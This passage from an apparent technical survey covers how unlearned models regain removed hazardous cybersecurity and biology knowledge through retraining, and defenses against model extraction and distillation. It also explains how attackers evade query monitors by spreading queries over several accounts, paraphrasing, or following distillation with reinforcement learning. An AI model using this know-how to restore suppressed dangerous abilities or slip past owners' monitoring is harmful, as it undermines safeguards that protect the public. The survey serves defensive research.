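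The formula alone would not reassure an owner much, since an attacker can run 3,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore also argue that extra steps on related text don't restore the details, because different texts call for different changes along minor directions, and these largely cancel out when the attacker trains on many texts together.

The formula also assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same directions as the removed text. Unrelated text would share the directions for grammar and general style but perhaps not those specific to the removed subject. This difference would explain why unrelated text restored the collapsed Yi-6B but did little after the more precise unlearning. The explanation is a conjecture, because Xiao and colleagues did not retrain on unrelated text.

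Their own attack, however, does withhold the answers. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the two parts so that one reveals little about the other, which means any test fact the model recovers must come mostly from its weights. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after retraining. Guessing would give about 25%.

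| Unlearning method | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MLP Breaking trains some of the model's layers to give outputs unlike their original ones. An attacker who had none of the tested facts could still restore nearly all of the lost cybersecurity score by retraining the model on other facts. CIR, an earlier technique, filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. MCU, the new method, removes those directions from the loss, so unlearning acts mainly on the minor directions.

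Combining MCU with CIR left little for retraining to recover and hardly affected general knowledge. But most of the protection came from CIR. On cybersecurity, MCU without CIR lowered the score after retraining only from 55.8% to 52.0%. These results still fit the theory, since both techniques steer unlearning away from the dominant directions.

### Networks with little to restore

An owner can avoid having to remove an ability by filtering the relevant text out of the data before pretraining. An attacker can still fine-tune the finished model on such text, so researchers measure how much fine-tuning it takes to teach the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered language models were more than ten times as resistant to this tampering as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

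The advantage of filtering over unlearning depends on how the owner filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion weights on medical text. A model whose owner had removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining data needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach baseline performance as a model unlearned with RMU. A model whose owner had dropped whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many, presumably because many medical passages survived in documents that the filter kept. The advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size.

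Training can also make a subject harder for a model to learn than if the subject had only been left out of its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated pretraining on filtered data with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained only on filtered data to predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. As with Spotter, the result is added difficulty in learning, not just missing knowledge.

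If a model already has the ability, its owner can apply unlearning to it and then distill it by training a student with random starting weights on its outputs. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the students relearned the ability much more slowly than their unlearned teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The protection was weaker when unlearning had removed less of the ability from the teacher. One arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, while a better one solved 1.3% and 80%.

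Training a new model costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Each weight becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.35. The damaged model then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it works again. At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation.

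The fresh weights matter for the same reason as in subliminal learning, where a student did not pick up its teacher's hidden skill when its starting weights differed from the teacher's. Extracting an unlearned model through a query service closely resembles this distillation, so a surrogate that starts from random weights would probably not inherit the suppressed ability. An attacker who stole the model's weights could restore that ability.

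Premise 4, that the attacker never sees the weights, is false for any unlearned model that its owner releases. If unlearning only suppressed the ability, premise 3 is also false, because the attacker starts from a network that still holds the relevant knowledge. Training on related text that doesn't contain the answers can then be enough to restore the ability, and sometimes unrelated text is too. Neither kind of text can supply knowledge missing from the weights, so an attacker facing a well-filtered or freshly distilled network has to find that knowledge elsewhere. This is easy for medicine, since the literature is public. *Deep Ignorance* argues that for dangerous subjects, good training data may be harder to get than the computing power to use it, because few people have the expertise to assemble the data.

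## Answers designed to mislead a copyist

Premise 1 is that a network's answers on artificial inputs do not determine its behavior on real ones. This is false for some small networks, because an attacker can recover them exactly, but an owner can try to make it true by having the service answer ordinary pictures correctly and return false answers for pictures that no customer would send. A surrogate trained on the false answers then learns the wrong task. This defense is difficult because the service must detect the artificial queries without also giving false answers to honest customers.

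### Wrong answers for unusual pictures

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, started from an observation about confidence. A CIFAR-10 classifier usually gives one class a probability close to 1 for a new CIFAR-10 photograph, but spreads its probability more widely on the pictures that attackers send. Their defense, Adaptive Misinformation, uses this difference:

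1. The owner trains the target to give evenly spread probabilities on a collection of unrelated pictures, which makes unusual inputs easier to recognize.
2. The owner trains a second network, $m$, to be wrong. Its loss is $-\log(1 - m(x)_y)$, where $y$ is the correct class, so the loss is small when the correct class gets almost no probability.
3. For each query, the service finds the target's highest probability, $y_{\max}$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$.
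4. The service returns a blend of the two networks' answers.

The blend is

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,m(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

where $\nu$ sets how sharply the service switches from one network to the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi set it to 1,000, so there is hardly any blending in practice. With a threshold of 0.9, a picture with a top probability of 0.95 gets the true answer and one with 0.85 gets the false one. The answers mix noticeably only within about 0.005 of the threshold.

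The defense was tested against attackers who sent 50,000 unrelated pictures and against attackers who started with 150 genuine pictures and altered them. It lowered the surrogates' accuracy by up to 40% and the target's accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Stronger protection reduces accuracy for honest users further. On a task with 17 kinds of flower, a surrogate reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defense that distorts every answer. But the target's accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 91%, so honest users got roughly five times as many wrong answers.

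Even that figure may be too low, because it comes from test pictures much like the training data, and customers also send blurred and badly lit photographs. An undefended classifier may still get these right, and the customer can at least see from a low probability that the answer is doubtful. Adaptive Misinformation replaces the doubtful answer with one chosen to be wrong, which seems hard to justify for a medical classifier.

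An attacker who knows about the defense could keep only the confident answers, since true answers have a high top probability. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the owner can adjust the probabilities until true and false answers look equally confident. They add that the attacker would need many more queries, because few artificial inputs get a true answer.

### Random answers for a generator

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, applied the idea to attacks that train a generator to find disagreement between surrogate and target. Their detector is a separate network, a vision transformer, which turns each picture into a list $h$ of 1,024 numbers. The owner records the average list $\mu_c$ for each class and a matrix $\Sigma_c$ that describes how the lists in that class vary. The score of a new picture is its distance from the nearest class, adjusted for this variation:

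$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

If the score is too high, the service returns a random answer with probability 0.7 and the true answer otherwise. An honest customer whose picture is flagged by mistake may therefore still get the true answer. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last row shows the accuracy for honest users.

| Attack | No defense | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
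|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, soft labels | 88.4 | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2 | 13.4 | 24.3 |
| DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Accuracy for honest users | 95.5 | 77.2 | 91.8 |

Both defenses ruin the surrogates. Adaptive Misinformation does so more thoroughly, but here it lowers accuracy for honest users by 18 points, far more than its designers reported. An owner can trade protection for accuracy by moving the threshold, so a fair comparison would set both defenses to give honest users the same accuracy. Gurve and colleagues test only one setting of each.

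The setup is also odd because the vision transformer classifies CIFAR-10 with 98% accuracy, better than the network it protects, so an owner who had the transformer would probably sell that instead. Another weakness is the random draw. If the service draws again each time, an attacker who repeats a hard-label query gets the right class 37% of the time and each wrong class 7% of the time. Repetition would expose the true answer, though this would take many more queries. The owner could prevent this by computing the draw from the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same answer.

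### Networks that fail outside their domain

An owner can also build the misleading answers into the network. Non-transferable learning, which dates from 2022, trains a network to work on one kind of picture and fail on another. Its original purpose was to stop customers from using a network for tasks they hadn't paid for. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{in}} - \min\left(1,\ \alpha\,L_{\text{out}}\,L_{\text{feat}}\right)$$

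where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary loss on the intended pictures. $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how much the network's outputs differ between intended and excluded pictures, $L_{\text{feat}}$ does the same for its internal values, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Training makes both differences large. One such network read house numbers with 93% accuracy and assigned practically every CIFAR-10 photograph to a single class.

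Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, studied what happens when an attacker uses a generator to copy such a network. Suppose the student already matches the teacher on house numbers. Producing more of them then earns the generator no reward. On photographs of animals, the teacher gives its fixed wrong class, which the student hasn't learned to predict, so the disagreement is large and the generator shifts toward producing similar images. The student then has to learn two conflicting sets of answers, and its accuracy on house numbers suffers.

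The teacher's batch normalization statistics may also influence the generator, because many distillation methods train it to match them. A non-transferable teacher is trained on pictures from both the intended and excluded domains, so its statistics describe a mixture of the two. When the researchers distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher with digits as the excluded domain, the generated pictures combined features of CIFAR-10 images and digits.

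Their remedy uses a side effect of the training. Excluded pictures end up in a tight cluster far from any class boundary, so small changes rarely alter their label, whereas intended pictures are easy to push across a boundary. The remedy adds three steps to each round:

1. Change each generated picture slightly, in the direction most likely to alter the teacher's label.
2. Train the student only on the original versions of the pictures whose label changed.
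3. Discard the others or, in the full version, train the student to disagree with the teacher on them.

The table gives the student's accuracy on the intended task, in percent, before and after adding this filter without the disagreement training. DFQ, CMI and NAYER are distillation methods.

| Method | House numbers, VGG | House numbers, ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own accuracy | 93.4 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
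| DFQ | 89.1 → 89.0 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.4 → 70.1 |
| CMI | 6.4 → 91.3 | 50.0 → 74.5 | 34.0 → 50.1 |
| NAYER | 6.4 → 91.2 | 54.8 → 88.1 | 49.4 → 61.2 |

The protection is uneven. Two copying methods failed completely on one house-number teacher, while DFQ came within about 4 points of it without any remedy. NAYER's 54.8% is an average of runs that differed by tens of points. The defense is also much weaker against an attacker with good data. A student trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs and a non-transferable teacher's answers reached 82.2%.

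All the figures in the table are for a copyist with full access to the teacher's weights, so the remedy is mainly useful for making a smaller copy. Hong and colleagues also tried extraction through queries alone, on house-number targets, and found that surrogates learned much less from protected targets than from ordinary ones, in some cases almost nothing. They did not test the remedy in that setting, where finding the right direction for each small change would take extra queries.

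### Queries that look natural

These defenses work only if the attacker's pictures look unusual or drift toward an excluded domain. A pretrained image generator produces natural-looking pictures from the first query, and real photographs of the right classes from another source would be even harder to flag. *DiMEx* describes an attack that uses such a generator and tests it against PRADA, an older detector that looks for unnatural distances between queries. PRADA reduced the attack's success only from 84.9% to 61.2%.

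The same study proposes watching sequences of queries instead, with two checks. One compares the target's answer with those of several small networks trained on parts of the owner's data, and flags pictures on which they disagree. The other follows the path of the queries through the target's internal values. If $h_t$ is the list of values just before the last layer for query $t$, the step from the previous query is $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The service then averages

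$$\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}$$

over the most recent queries. The result is near 1 if the steps keep going in the same direction, as might happen when an attacker gradually improves a picture.

On CIFAR-10, the first check alone cut attack success to 55.4%, the second to 41.2%, and both together to 21.6%. Honest users lost 1.4 points of accuracy, and query time rose from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds. These are good results, but *DiMEx* doesn't define attack success, and 84.9% isn't among the fidelity scores it reports for its own attack.

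The explanation of the second check is also doubtful. *DiMEx* predicts an average near 0 for honest users because their queries are unrelated. But a jump to a distant random point is usually followed by a jump back, so unrelated queries should average about −0.5. The attack sends batches of slightly altered copies scattered around one picture, and steps within a batch should reverse in the same way. Something evidently revealed the attack, but it may not have been a steady drift. A harmless customer sending video frames from a moving car might well produce a steady drift.

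A larger problem is deciding which queries belong together. The experiment doesn't include an attacker who knows about the check, mixes in unrelated queries or divides the work among several accounts. Kariyappa and Qureshi had already objected that monitoring individual users fails when several of them cooperate. The owner would have to link the accounts, perhaps through payment details or similar queries, before the attacker finishes.

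### Altering a language model's reasoning

Someone copying a language model can ask the same questions as any customer, so looking for unusual inputs does little to detect copying. Some defenses therefore alter everyone's answers, in the hope that people can still use the text but a model trained on it will learn little.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this token by token. The owner doesn't know which student the copyist will train, so a small public model stands in for it. With $\theta_P$ for this model's weights and $\ell$ for its loss on a task such as math, the owner computes the gradient $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ makes the model slightly worse at the task. For each possible next token $v$, the owner then compares the two versions:

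$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v;\,\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(v;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

If the worsened version rates a token more highly, a student that learned to imitate that token would get worse. At a temperature of 1, the protected model chooses each token with a probability proportional to $p(v)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$, where $p(v)$ is its normal probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. If three tokens have normal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and $\lambda\Delta$ values of −0.4, 0.4 and 0, their new probabilities are 42%, 47% and 11%, so the second token becomes the most likely.

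In one experiment, the protected model still solved 70% of the math problems, but a student model trained on its answers performed worse than before training. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, had the same effect on the student only when the protected model's accuracy fell to 20%.

The defense doesn't guarantee that ordinary users get coherent answers, though the owner can turn it down. In one sample answer, from a setting with about 71% accuracy, the model repeats the word "fiber", apologizes that it can't help with sales calculations, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes other cases where the model reasons incoherently in mixed languages but gets the final answer right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that such flaws make the altered text statistically distinguishable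 from clean text, so a copyist could notice the defense. Both papers propose versions that keep the reasoning readable.

Most tests also assume a copyist who doesn't try to get around the defense. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for testing such defenses, deliberately uses an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers, because a defense that fails against this attacker will fail against anyone. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defense works. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a defense that changes the style of the reasoning, and finds that running the answers through a paraphrasing program doesn't restore their value for training.

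*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious objection that a real copyist would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices problems and training favors its correct answers. The researchers trained small students on answers altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After distillation, the students were worse than one trained on clean answers. After reinforcement learning, the gap had almost disappeared at the two lower strengths, and these students outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and no owner could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance.

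These students had only half a billion weights and were trained only on math, so the result may not hold for large models, but the reasoning behind it is more general. A researcher and a copyist who ask for the same proof need the same steps, so an answer that omits or garbles them fails both. Javaheri and colleagues therefore expect defenses that analyze many queries together to work better, although the ones in use seem to detect copying only afterward.

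### Shared randomness across accounts

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, proposed in May a defense that leaves the model's probabilities alone. A language model picks each token at random according to those probabilities, using random numbers that a program computes from a starting value called a seed. The defense changes only the choice of seed:

1. The service assigns each question to a group of similar questions.
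2. It counts how many questions from the same account have fallen into that group so far.
3. It computes the seed from the group and the count, using a secret rule, and generates the answer as usual.

The defense gives independent answers when one account repeats a question, but the same answer when different accounts each ask it once. A copyist who sends the same question from 50 accounts therefore pays for 49 duplicates. The defense is meant to counter the kind of campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which a copyist spreads queries over many accounts to avoid attention.

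If the random number generator is sound, any single account is guaranteed answers that follow the model's normal probabilities, and repeated answers are independent of one another. The guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons between accounts, so a research group that uses many accounts for an evaluation would see less variety than it should.

Standard theory bounds the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. For $K$ accounts with $T$ queries each, this bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{KT}$. If all accounts receive the same answers, it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes it about seven times larger with 50 accounts. The table shows how much accuracy real students lost, with accuracy in percent. GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

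| Test and student | Before distillation | Normal answers | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students scored 5 to 13 points lower, but they kept 56% to 81% of what they would have gained from normal answers. The test also favored the defense, because the copyist sent ten wordings of every question. Someone who sent ten different questions would receive fewer near-duplicates and probably lose less. Training a student on a single wording of each question would have shown whether the other nine helped under the defense.

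Imperfect sharing can weaken the effect a great deal. In a test with image generators, the researchers varied both the proportion of common randomness and the proportion of queries that the service grouped correctly. The FID of the student's pictures (a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better) was normally 8.5. It rose to 29.8 when both proportions were 1, but only to 9.2 when both were 0.7.

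Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copyist might get around the grouping by keeping similar questions in one account or rewording them until they fall into different groups. They offer no formal guarantee against this. Keeping the questions in one account would at least make that account unusually busy, which ordinary monitoring can catch. The team also tested its student models immediately after distillation, so it is unclear whether the loss would survive the kind of further training that undid antidistillation sampling.
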